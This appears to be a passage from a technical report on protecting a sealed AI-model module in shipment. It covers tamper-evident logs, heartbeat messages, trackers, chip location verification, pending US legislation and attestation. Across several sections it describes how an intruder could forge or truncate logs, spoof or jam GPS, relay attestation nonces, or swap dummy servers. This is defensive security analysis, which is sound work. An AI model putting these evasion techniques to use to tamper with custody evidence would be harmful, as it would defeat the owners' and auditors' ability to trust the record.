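To reconcile the two records, the recipient first matches each handover with the log entries closest to it in time. The module stopped moving six minutes before the clerk signed for it, about as expected. The recipient then looks for events that appear in only one record. The custody record places the module in a locked depot on Tuesday night with its seals intact, but the log shows that somebody moved it at 02:17, plugged it in and tried to start it. This may have been a curious night clerk or an intruder. The log cannot identify the person, but the custody record narrows the search to people with access to the depot.

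The opposite mismatch can be just as serious. If the driver's van covered 400 km on Wednesday afternoon but the log shows no movement, either the movement sensor failed or the module was not in the van.

### What Microsoft records about its Data Boxes

Azure Data Box is a storage appliance that Microsoft ships to customers, who fill it with data and send it back for upload to Microsoft's cloud. It is a good example of a commercial custody system. It mostly carries data in the opposite direction from a model delivery, but Microsoft keeps similar custody logs for export orders, in which the customer receives the data.

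Microsoft's *Tracking and event logging for your Azure Data Box* includes a sample order history from 2018 and 2019. The return trip from Brighton to Amsterdam took about 71 hours, almost as long as the invented one. The carrier's scans show the device leaving London on a Friday evening and reaching Amsterdam on Monday morning, with no entry for more than 55 hours. The day after delivery, staff completed a "physical verification" and started the device. An automatic check for anomalies finished one second later and found none. The history gives no details of either check.

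The device also keeps its own log. Microsoft's *Audit logs for your Azure Data Box and Azure Data Box Heavy* lists start-ups, shutdowns, restarts after an unclean shutdown, successful and failed logins, the locking and unlocking of encrypted disks, and data erasure. These are all events in a running operating system, so they cannot cover periods when the device is switched off, as the log of a battery-powered monitoring circuit can.

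Customers can see the custody logs only after Microsoft has erased the device, which in the sample was 18 days after its return. Microsoft's two pages also give conflicting instructions for getting the logs: look in the customer's own storage account, or file a support ticket. The delay is acceptable for a company that wants logs to show its auditors later, but the recipient of a model module needs to read the log before anyone releases the decryption key.

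Microsoft describes its logs as "immutable" but doesn't explain what would stop someone who controls the device from changing them. The sender and recipient of a module that spends a night in a depot need a reason to believe its log.

### Linking the entries

A hash chain makes it hard to change one entry and leave the others alone. If *mᵢ* is the *i*-th entry and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, the module computes

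*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *mᵢ*)

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash depends on the entry and on the hash before it, so it depends on the whole log up to that point. Changing entry 38 changes *h*₃₈ and every hash after it, up to *h*₆₀.

The hash chain gives little protection by itself. An intruder who changes entry 38 can recalculate the remaining 23 hashes in well under a millisecond, and the new chain is as consistent as the old one. The chain helps only if someone outside the module already has one of the later hashes, or if the module authenticates the hashes with a secret that the intruder lacks.

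The obvious secret is a key for message authentication codes, but an intruder who takes over the monitoring circuit gets whatever key it holds. Forward-secure authentication limits the damage by changing the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee (2001), in work that dates back to 1998, applied the idea to access logs. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, combined it with a hash chain. In a simplified version of their scheme, the sender loads a first key *K*₁ into the module and keeps a copy. For each entry, the circuit then does the following:

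1. It computes the hash *hᵢ* and a tag *tᵢ* = MAC(*Kᵢ*, *hᵢ*), and stores both with the entry.
2. It computes the next key, *Kᵢ*₊₁ = *H*(*Kᵢ*).
3. It erases *Kᵢ*.

A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The sender can start from *K*₁ and compute every later key, but someone who finds *K*₄₁ in the module cannot work back to *K*₄₀. The scheme works only if the circuit erases the old keys, so the current key should be kept in the same small battery-backed memory as the module's other secrets.

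Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each entry with its own key. The sender could give an insurer only the keys to the movement entries, and the insurer could read those entries but not alter them undetected. The scheme also works without a network. In one version they describe, couriers carry the set-up messages on diskettes, and someone can read a hash aloud over the telephone as an extra check.

However, anyone who has *K*₁ can forge the entire log. If only the sender has it, the recipient must trust the sender not to rewrite the record of a trip that went badly. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses public-key cryptography to separate writing a log from verifying it. The module would sign its entries, which suits a sender and recipient who might end up in a dispute.

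### An intruder after entry 40

Suppose the intruder at the depot was more skilful than the log above suggests, and took control of the monitoring circuit just after entry 40. The intruder now has the 40 entries with their hashes and tags, and the key *K*₄₁. Entries 37 to 40 record the break-in, so the intruder wants to delete them.

| What the intruder does | What the sender finds |
|---|---|
| Changes entry 38 | The tags on entries 38 to 40 do not match |
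| Replaces entries 37 to 40 with harmless ones | The new tags do not match, because the module no longer holds *K*₃₇ to *K*₄₀ |
| Keeps entries 1 to 40 and writes false ones from 41 on | Everything matches |
| Deletes entries 37 to 40 and stops the log | Entries 1 to 36 match, and the log ends there |

The boundary is not quite exact because, as Schneier and Kelsey point out, an intruder who gets in before the circuit has erased *K*₄₀ can also forge entry 40.

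The sender also has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey treat a correct tag on the latest hash as proof that the whole log is intact, but Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, describe an attack that defeats this check. The intruder changes entry 38, recalculates the hashes and leaves the old tags unchanged. From entry 41 on, the intruder has the right keys, so all the new tags are correct. A sender who checks only the tag on entry 60 would accept the altered log. Checking all 60 tags reveals the mismatch at entries 38 to 40 and takes almost no extra time.

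No cryptographic method protects the log entries a module writes after an intruder takes control. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a sufficiently sneaky attacker might fake an attack hours after the real one. An intruder who got in without triggering any sensor could log a false tamper alarm for Thursday morning, when driver B had the module, and make the sender blame the wrong person. A valid log is therefore weak evidence against a carrier. The log is most useful if the sensors react before the intruder gains control, because the intruder then cannot remove the alarm without being detected.

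Truncation means cutting off the end of a log. Ma and Tsudik showed that the schemes of Bellare and Yee, Schneier and Kelsey, and Holt all allow it. Truncation is hard to detect because every remaining tag is correct and events happen at irregular times, so nobody knows how many entries there should be. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes truncation as a threat to every system that stores unencrypted tags next to readable entries, and its own system encrypts the tags.

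Several additions make truncation easier to detect in the invented shipment:

- **Regular entries.** If the module writes an entry every hour, a log that ends on Tuesday evening is plainly too short. Ma and Tsudik dislike this approach because it ties up the machine's resources, but 72 extra entries would cost a module almost nothing.
- **A closing entry.** The module writes a final entry on arrival and then erases the last key. A log without one is incomplete, and the intruder cannot add one after entry 36 without *K*₃₇.
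- **A hardware counter.** A separate chip counts the entries and cannot count backwards. If it reads 40 and the log has 36 entries, four are missing. This fails if the intruder can replace the chip.
- **Outside copies.** At each handover, the module shows its entry count and latest hash, and both people copy them into the custody record. It could also send them by radio in its heartbeats.

Copies made only at handovers would not have caught this intruder. The clerk's copy from Tuesday evening would show 36 entries, the same number the intruder wants to leave in the log. Schneier and Kelsey describe the choice as a trade-off between how often an attacker might take over a machine and how often the machine reports. If designers expected a takeover every minute, the machine would have to send out its entries at least once or twice a minute.

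Ma and Tsudik's own solution combines all the tags into one. In a simple version, the module computes *aᵢ* = *H*(*aᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *tᵢ*) after each entry, then erases *aᵢ*₋₁ and *tᵢ*. The intruder finds *a*₄₀ but needs *a*₃₆ to make the shortened log look valid. The module should never display the combined tag at a handover, because the intruder could have noted it down on Tuesday. One drawback is that a single damaged bit makes the whole log fail verification, with no indication of where the damage is.

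It also matters who keeps the outside copies. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes audit trails for AI agents, notes that the integrity checks on Amazon's cloud logs require trust in Amazon as the operator, so they don't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. For a module, the sender and recipient should each keep copies, or a time-stamping service that neither controls could keep them.

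### Proving one entry without showing the rest

With a hash chain, proving that an old entry belongs to the log means going through everything that came after it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead. For four entries, as in the example in Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, the module hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

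*R*₄ = *H*( *H*(*a* ‖ *b*) ‖ *H*(*c* ‖ *d*) )

The hash at the top, *R*₄, depends on all four entries. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the module supplies the entry, *d* and *H*(*a* ‖ *b*). The verifier computes *c* from the entry, combines it with the other two values and checks that the result is *R*₄. This is an inclusion proof, and the verifier never sees the other three entries.

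A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains all of an older one. When the log has eight entries, the tree has a second half with its own top hash *S*, and *R*₈ = *H*(*R*₄ ‖ *S*). A sender who wrote down *R*₄ earlier needs only *S* to check that the first four entries are unchanged. For other lengths, the proof needs a few more hashes but works the same way.

Both kinds of proof stay short as the log grows. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach give a proof size of 3 KB, while a hash chain might need 800 MB. If the module recorded a reading every second, it would have 259,200 entries after 72 hours, and an inclusion proof would take 18 hashes, or 576 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so speed should not be a problem.

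A log of 60 entries doesn't need the tree, because the module can hand over the whole log. The tree becomes useful if the log is very long, or if the sender wants to show a carrier the entry about Wednesday night and keep the others private. If an entry is short and predictable, someone who has its hash can hash every likely text until one matches, so the module should add a random number to each entry.

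The tree has the same weakness as the chain, since the top hash only helps if someone outside has a copy. Crosby and Wallach therefore want the machine to send out each new top hash immediately, and they assume that at least one checker is honest. The checkers also have to compare the top hashes they receive, because a compromised module could keep two versions of its log and show one to the sender and the other to the recipient, with valid proofs for both.

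### Clocks, flat batteries and full logs

The chain proves the order of the entries but not their times, which come from the module's own clock. Drift is seldom a problem, because a quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses about 5 seconds in 72 hours, but an intruder who controls the circuit can set the clock to any time. A copy of a hash kept outside the module limits how false the recorded times can be, because every entry the hash covers must have existed when somebody made the copy.

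People's clocks cause more trouble. Microsoft's sample order history has a column marked UTC, but its times for the carrier's scans match the local times in Amsterdam and Brighton. Amsterdam is two hours ahead of UTC in early October, so either the UTC times or the local times must be wrong. An error like that in the custody record could create a false conflict with the module's log or hide a real one.

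An intruder can blame missing log entries on a power failure. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) studies an attacker who deletes the latest entries and makes the gap look like a crash. The paper assumes the attacker is an insider who can choose which events the system logs and can read the log file after each one. It proposes a system and proves it secure against such an insider in its model.

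In a sealed computer, the recipient has another way to check whether a dead battery caused a gap in the log. If the same battery powers the monitoring circuit and the key memory, a real power failure also erases the module's identity key. So if the log stops on Tuesday evening but the module can still prove its identity on Thursday, the battery did not fail. The logging software could still have crashed by itself, so the monitoring circuit should restart it automatically and record the restart.

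Schneier and Kelsey assume that the log never fills up, but an attacker could try to fill it. Ma and Tsudik put the overhead of a hash and a tag at 64 bytes or more per entry. With 200 bytes for the event, 1 GB holds about 3.8 million entries. At one entry a second, the space lasts 44 days, but an attacker who could trigger a thousand events a second would fill it in 63 minutes. If the module then overwrites its oldest entries, the attacker can wipe out the record of the break-in. The module should instead merge repeated events into one entry with a count, and reserve some space for tamper alarms.

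None of these measures helps with events that the sensors don't detect. If a thief copies the encrypted drive through a hole in an unmonitored part of the case, the recipient gets a log with correct tags, no gaps and a closing entry, but no record of the theft. Schneier and Kelsey likewise conclude that, under their own scheme, nobody can be certain a machine was uncompromised at any given time, because an attack might succeed without being logged.

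### Recording from outside the machine

Better cryptography cannot fix this, because the log still depends on the module's own sensors and circuits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a proposal published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, avoid relying on a machine's own account by recording its traffic from outside. They have in mind an international agreement on AI, under which one side (the prover) runs a data centre and the other (the verifier) wants to know that it does no undeclared work. It would operate roughly as follows:

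1. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of the packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
4. The prover stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes, and the prover has to supply the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the computation.

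Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the prover a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the prover can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaking. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

The sealed computer has only one network port, so a single gateway would be enough once the computer is running at the site. The amount of data is also manageable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators would, in the worst case, produce 1,260 petabytes of stored traffic and 200 petabytes of hashes per year. A module with eight accelerators would proportionally produce about 100 terabytes of traffic and 16 terabytes of hashes, and hashing larger groups of packets would considerably reduce the volume of hashes.

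When the verifier repeats a computation, the answer may differ slightly for innocent reasons, so a cheater can still hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token (a word or part of a word) of output. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 Mbit/s this way, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Eight accelerators, each also producing 2,000 tokens a second, would leak 1,600 bits a second and take about 158 years to send the same model. The method therefore suits a single module better than the data centres it was meant for.

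Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also assume that guards and sensors rule out every other way to send data, such as a hidden radio.

A traffic recorder is no use during the trip, when the module has no traffic. The same principle could apply, though, if the recipient put a second logger, from a different maker, in the same crate. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two machines can regularly record each other's latest hash in their logs. To hide the visit to the depot, an intruder would then have to take over both loggers before either recorded anything. The second logger should measure something different, such as light inside the crate, so that it can detect events the first one misses.

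Naci Cankaya's working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, develops the traffic idea further. It keeps the devices that collect evidence as simple as possible and separate from those that evaluate it. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras or sensors watch the hardware continuously. Seals and physically unclonable functions are only an extra layer, because Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee the detection of tampering by a highly capable state without such monitoring. A module that spends a night in an ordinary depot would lack that monitoring, though Cankaya has the most capable states in mind and most shipments will face weaker attackers.

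Cankaya also raises a problem for any audit trail. A hash mismatch may result from cheating, a software bug or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and the mismatch alone does not reveal which. If the two sides dismiss every mismatch as a fault, a cheater can use that excuse, but if they treat every fault as cheating, their agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to find out which false alarms are typical, and agreeing on how to investigate. For the invented shipment, the sender could first ship a few modules without weights along the same route to learn how often a depot clerk plugs one in.

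## What can be monitored while the module is moving?

In the hypothetical shipment, somebody connected the sealed computer to mains power at 02:26 on Wednesday, and the recipient found the log entry 30 hours later, on Thursday morning. If the module had sent reports during the trip, the sender could have telephoned the depot the same night. Reporting in transit requires a way to get messages out of a closed metal case and somebody who can act on them.

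### What each sensor can show

| Signal | What a reading supports | Innocent causes of an odd reading |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The receiver was near this place at this time | Tall buildings, a metal roof |
| Shock | The module fell, or something hit it | Potholes, careless loading |
| Tilt | Somebody lifted or turned it | Ramps, a forklift |
| Temperature | Cold or heat could explain other readings | An unheated cargo hold |
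| Light inside the case | Light got in | A badly fitting panel |
| Enclosure state | A monitored surface has changed | Temperature drift, a hard knock |
| Battery charge | The monitoring circuit had power and used about as much as expected | Cold, an ageing cell |

Only the light and enclosure readings give direct evidence of whether somebody opened the case. The others mostly help to interpret them. For example, a drift in the mesh reading is less worrying if the temperature is falling by 20 degrees at the same time than if the module is in a warm depot and has just tipped onto its side.

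Shocks are easy to miss because they are so brief. When a dropped module lands, its average deceleration in g (multiples of gravity) is roughly the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. If packing foam stops a one-metre fall over one centimetre, the module experiences about 100 g for less than 5 milliseconds. A circuit that reads its sensor four times a second would probably record nothing, so the sensor has to wake the circuit when it detects a shock.

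Battery readings can reveal unexpected activity as well as a coming power failure. A charge that falls too fast suggests that something in the module was running when it should have been idle. If the charge rises during the trip, somebody has charged or replaced the battery.

### A tracker on the crate or a monitor inside?

Satellite signals are too weak to get through a closed metal case, so position data nearly always comes from a tracker on or in the packaging. This tracker shows only where the packaging is. If a thief unpacks the module and leaves the crate in the van, the tracker will still record a normal trip. The light, tilt and enclosure readings come from a monitor inside the sealed boundary, so they are evidence about the module itself.

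US authorities have used trackers on AI hardware for a different purpose, to catch illegal diversion. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (The Nation Thailand, 2025), a Reuters report from August 2025, cites two people with direct knowledge of location trackers in shipments that investigators thought might be illegally diverted. Five others in the supply chain knew of trackers in deliveries of Dell and Super Micro servers. According to BusinessDay's version of the report, they said the trackers were usually in the packaging. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) adds that some were inside the servers.

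Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had tracked chips or when they started, and the five people did not know who had installed the trackers or at what point on the route. Investigators who want to know which country a server ended up in can accept a tracker that works only some of the time, but the recipient of a model module cannot, because they need to know what happened to one particular box.

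Something attached to the outside of a module may prove little, as a 2026 criminal case shows. US prosecutors accuse three men linked to Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports the allegation that the conspirators used a hair dryer to loosen stickers from genuine Nvidia products, then put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that the real machines had already gone to China, and that one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. An intruder could move a tracker in the same way as a sticker.

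The sender can compare the movements recorded by the tracker and by the monitor inside the module. If both record a 40-minute stop at noon, the tracker and the module were probably travelling together. If the tracker moves while the module is still, somebody has separated them. The comparison works best on a road trip with many stops, and is almost useless while both are on a shelf overnight.

### What goes into a heartbeat

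A heartbeat is a regular authenticated message reporting that the module is present and has detected no tampering. The sealed computer has no radio, because a radio would give attackers another way in. Its monitoring circuit could instead use a flashing light source in the case wall to send each message to a relay in the crate. The relay would have the radio, the satellite receiver and a larger battery. It could lose or delay messages but could not forge them.

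Once an hour, the circuit would put together a message like this:

1. It adds one to a counter and writes down the new value (4 bytes).
2. It adds the time from its own clock (8 bytes).
3. It adds the enclosure state, with one bit for each sensor that has detected something since the sender closed the case (2 bytes).
4. It adds the latest hash from the log (32 bytes).
5. It computes a MAC over all of this with the key it shares with the sender, and attaches the result (16 bytes).

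At 62 bytes each, 72 messages total less than 5 kB. When a message arrives, the module's sender checks the MAC. The counter must be higher than in the last message, or somebody may be replaying an old one. The time should be close to the sender's own. The sender then stores the log hash outside the module, to compare with the log when the module arrives.

The alarm bits should stay set once triggered. Otherwise an intruder could open and close the lid between two messages, and the second message would look normal.

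A module that erases its keys when somebody opens it can no longer authenticate an alarm. The circuit could get round this by preparing one alarm message, complete with its MAC, each time it sends a normal heartbeat. If a sensor trips, the circuit erases every key and sends the prepared message. An intruder who found this message in memory could use it only to raise an alarm.

A correct heartbeat doesn't show where the module is. Thieves who took the whole crate could keep the module and relay running in a garage, and every message would pass the sender's checks.

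### How many missing messages should raise an alarm?

If an hourly message doesn't arrive, the module's sender can't tell from its absence alone whether a thief has destroyed the relay, the van is in a tunnel, or the module is on an aircraft. Flights cause longer gaps because trackers approved for air freight generally switch off their radios in the air, so a 12-hour flight means about 12 missed messages in a row.

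Suppose first that each message has a 5% chance of getting lost, independently of the others. Over 72 hours the sender should expect to lose 3.6 messages. If a single missing message raises an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm on the trip is

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 0.975

or 97.5%. For an alarm on three missing messages in a row, the run can start with the first message, or with any of the next 69 if the message just before it arrived. Adding up these chances gives

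0.05³ + 69 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.008

or about 0.8%.

| Messages | Alarm after | Chance of a false alarm per trip | Longest gap without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 1 missing | 97.5% | Almost 1 hour |
| Hourly | 2 in a row | 16% | Almost 2 hours |
| Hourly | 3 in a row | 0.8% | Almost 3 hours |
| Every minute | 5 in a row | 0.1% | Almost 5 minutes |

Johnston's team needed no more than about half an hour to defeat any seal in its larger study, so even the strictest hourly rule leaves an intruder enough time between messages. But getting through a mesh unnoticed should take much longer, and the monitoring circuit keeps checking its sensors between messages. The gap therefore matters most when an intruder can stop the circuit or make it miss the intrusion.

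Sending a message every minute looks far better in the table, with a shorter gap and fewer false alarms, but the advantage depends on messages being lost independently, which is least realistic at short intervals. A van that has no signal at 15:00 probably has none at 15:01 either, and five minutes without signal in a tunnel or on a rural road would cause an alarm.

Explaining a silence afterwards is more useful. The relay can store messages it could not send and forward them when its signal returns, with their original counters and times. Even if the relay has lost them, the counter in the next heartbeat helps show whether the module was still producing messages. If the counter stood at 20 before a 12-hour silence and the next message is number 33, the module produced 12 messages that nobody received. If the next message is number 21, the circuit was not running for most of that time, and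 the sender needs to find out why.

For a flight, the sender can suspend the alarm at take-off and restart it soon after the aircraft's actual arrival. An intruder who knows the timetable will prefer to tamper with the module during those hours, so the first message after landing deserves closer inspection than the others.

### Electronic seals and cameras

Nuclear inspectors have long used seals that store readings. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a reusable electronic seal that sends pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and records when somebody opens or closes the loop. An inspector reads the record on a later visit, or the seal sends it to a remote monitoring system. On a module, such a seal would add dates and times to the evidence from a fibre seal, but it would need a battery.

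Electronic cargo seals usually combine a bolt or cable on a container door with a small radio that sends the seal's number and condition to readers at ports and border posts. An international standard for them, ISO 18185, dates from 2007. These seals monitor only the bolt or cable, not the container's walls or the module inside. Without a mobile or satellite connection, they can report only where there is a reader. In Johnston's first study, every seal was defeated, including the three electronic ones.

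Avellar and Grunewald describe how the IAEA supplements seals with surveillance cameras, which sit in tamper-indicating housings and monitor nuclear material while no inspector is present. They also mention a laser curtain, in which scanners and cameras monitor an invisible boundary around an item, so an intruder would have to deceive both to hide a theft. For remote inspections of data centres, they suggest placing each camera in view of another and giving it a cryptographic certificate, because AI can now replace a live picture with a synthetic one.

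Cameras like these can't follow a van, but one in the depot where the hypothetical module spent Tuesday night might have shown who moved it.

### False positions and jamming

Satellite signals are so weak at ground level that a small transmitter can drown them out, leaving the tracker unable to determine its position. A jammer for mobile networks stops the tracker from reporting at all. To the sender, both kinds of jamming look like the ordinary loss of signal in a tunnel.

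Spoofing is more dangerous because the tracker calculates a wrong position from false signals and reports it as normal. In 2013, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys used false GPS signals to steer a yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with the owner's permission, and the ship's instruments raised no alarm. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed resistance to GPS spoofing as an unsolved question for AI chips in 2024. Europe's Galileo system now signs its navigation data, which makes it harder to forge, but someone could still record genuine signals and replay them after a delay.

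A heartbeat's MAC does not protect against a spoofed position, because it only protects the message from changes made after the relay has calculated its position. The sender can compare the reported position with nearby mobile masts, the planned route and the movements that the module recorded. A spoofer would then have to fake a trip whose stops and turns match the readings from the sensors inside the case. Most thieves would find it easier to jam the tracker, so missing heartbeats need a response even though they usually have an innocent cause.

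### Where chip location verification stands

Some AI chips can give evidence of their location without satellites. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a nonce, which the chip signs and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Hong Kong would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

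With several landmarks, the circles overlap and narrow down the area. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also describes a statistical version, which uses each landmark's past delays to estimate the most likely location. This version is more precise but easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could slow replies by sending them on a detour, or speed them up with unusually fast private lines. A fast line can mislead an estimate based on typical delays, but it can't carry replies faster than the speed of light. Someone who takes over a landmark server can falsify its measurements directly.

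They estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small for a chipmaker. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found such checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, and recommended combining the checks with a few inspections.

TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported in December 2025 on Nvidia's plans for optional software that would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Nvidia says a program on each running server sends readings to the cloud, and checks of the chips' integrity run daily or on demand.

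Nvidia's tracking service was voluntary at first. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, although Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use the service. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that it covers more than 100,000 processors.

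The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. The same month, the chip industry's association called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could track chips, but had never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress still had to pass it.

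Even then, the law might not require chips to report their location. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists periodic audits at the customer's site among the permitted methods and gives the Commerce Department a year to require one. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The objection is fair, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

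None of this helps much with a module in transit. Avellar and Grunewald note that the delay method works only once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it cannot detect a diversion on the way. The invented module is going to a site with no outside connection, so the method won't work after arrival either. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. An isolated site would then presumably need a way to verify licences offline.

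### Should the module travel silently?

A module that only stores its readings has no radio link for an intruder to attack, needs no mobile coverage, and emits no signal that could reveal its presence. Encryption hides what a heartbeat contains, but anyone with suitable equipment can still detect that something in the van transmits every hour. The mobile network and the tracking company will also have records of a transmitting module's route, which a dishonest employee at either could sell. A cargo worth stealing may therefore be safer in an ordinary-looking crate without a tracker.

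If a module sends no reports while it is moving, theft or tampering may be discovered late. In the invented shipment, the longest stretch between two handovers runs from 08:00 on Monday to 18:30 on Tuesday. If driver A's van disappeared just after collection, the sender might hear nothing for 34 and a half hours. If a thief opened the module and put it back, no one would notice until Thursday.

The value of learning about tampering before the module arrives depends on what the sender can do about it. If the key to the weights is in the module, even hourly heartbeats can be too slow, since copying 1 TB through a 5 Gbit/s port takes less than half an hour. If the sender releases the key later, they only need to learn about tampering before then, and a stored log read on arrival may be early enough. Live reports are most useful for recovering a stolen module, and only if guards or police can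 reach it.

A crate that transmits only when something goes wrong would normally be silent, but a jammer could block its alarm, and the sender would assume that all was well. Heartbeats at irregular times avoid this flaw and are harder to pick out than hourly ones. Another option is the carrier's own vehicle tracker, since a van with one attracts no attention.

Escorts can also report on a shipment. The armed guards who brought OpenAI's briefcases to Los Alamos could have telephoned at any time without a transmitter in the luggage, though they could not have noticed a fault in a mesh. The hypothetical shipment has no escort, and its sender should keep the full log inside the module whether or not the crate has a relay. A relay is worth adding if somebody can respond within an hour or two. If nobody can, the sender would learn of a theft on Monday evening but could do little except withhold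 the key.

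## How can the recipient tell that the right device arrived, unaltered?

By 08:30 on Thursday, the recipient of the hypothetical shipment has a computer with two intact seals and a complete log, which includes an unusual 15 minutes at the depot. The log is good evidence about the monitoring circuit that wrote it, but little evidence about the processors, accelerators and drives around that circuit. The box could still be an identical-looking substitute, or the genuine computer with an extra component inside. The added component is harder to detect because the computer would still pass most identity tests.

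To confirm that the right module arrived, the recipient has to make it use the private key that goes with its certificate, on a message nobody could have predicted. Checking the serial number is not enough, because serial numbers are easy to copy. Checking the certificate alone is not enough either. Only the manufacturer can sign a new certificate, but anyone can read the one stored in the module, so a counterfeiter can copy the whole file and the manufacturer's signature will still be valid. The counterfeiter does not have the private key, so a counterfeit module cannot pass the test.

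### Attestation, step by step

Attestation does this, and it also covers the software that the module has started. For the sealed computer, it would go like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer puts a private key in a security chip or processor and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Before dispatch, the sender starts the finished computer and records its public key and the hashes of its start-up software. The hashes are the reference values. The sender signs this record and sends it to the recipient by a separate route.
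3. On arrival, the recipient switches the computer on. A program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), stores the hash, and only then starts the bootloader. The bootloader does the same for the core of the operating system, which does the same for the program that runs the model.
4. The recipient's laptop sends the computer a nonce.
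5. The computer signs a report containing the nonce and all the hashes.
6. The laptop checks the signature against the public key from step 2, checks the nonce, and compares the hashes with the reference values.

Engineers call step 3 measured boot. An altered bootloader could record a false hash for whatever it starts next, but the previous stage has already stored the bootloader's own hash, which will not match the expected value. SPDM applies a similar exchange to a single card.

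Nothing measures the program that runs first, so everyone has to assume that it is correct. It belongs to the root of trust, the part of a device on which all the other checks depend. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, recommends keeping the root of trust as small and simple as possible. If it is built into hardware, attackers cannot easily change it, but its maker cannot easily fix a mistake in it either.

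He also distinguishes attestation from secure boot, in which a device refuses to run software that its manufacturer has not signed. Secure boot needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, while attestation needs a private key that nobody can read. A module should have both, because secure boot alone might accept an old, genuinely signed version of the software with a known flaw, whereas attestation would show the recipient the old version's hash. Some manufacturers also lock start-up until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This lock would have stopped whoever tried to start the computer in the depot at 02:30.

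The nonce shows that the computer signed the report after the laptop sent its request, but it doesn't show when the computer took the measurements. *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's description of how attestation works, warns that the values in a report may be much older than the signature. If somebody took over the operating system an hour after it started, the hashes from start-up would still be correct. The recipient should therefore restart the computer immediately before the check.

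A look-alike could also pass the check by using a hidden radio to send the nonce to the stolen genuine module and relay its answer. An isolated site can prevent this by running the check in a shielded room. The genuine module can also make a new key pair and include the public key in its signed report. If the recipient encrypts everything with that key, the look-alike can relay messages but cannot read them.

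### Two ways to build it: TPM and DICE

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or a protected part of another chip, that holds the private key and a set of registers for the hashes. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only add a measurement *mᵢ* to what is already there:

*rᵢ* = *H*(*rᵢ*₋₁ ‖ *mᵢ*)

This is the same kind of hash chain as in the module's log, but it starts from zero at each restart. If an intruder changes one bit of the bootloader, no later program can restore the expected final value.

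Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other parts to take measurements and supply the hashes. If the first program to run supplies the expected hash for altered software, the TPM will sign that hash. The first program must therefore be stored where an intruder cannot rewrite it.

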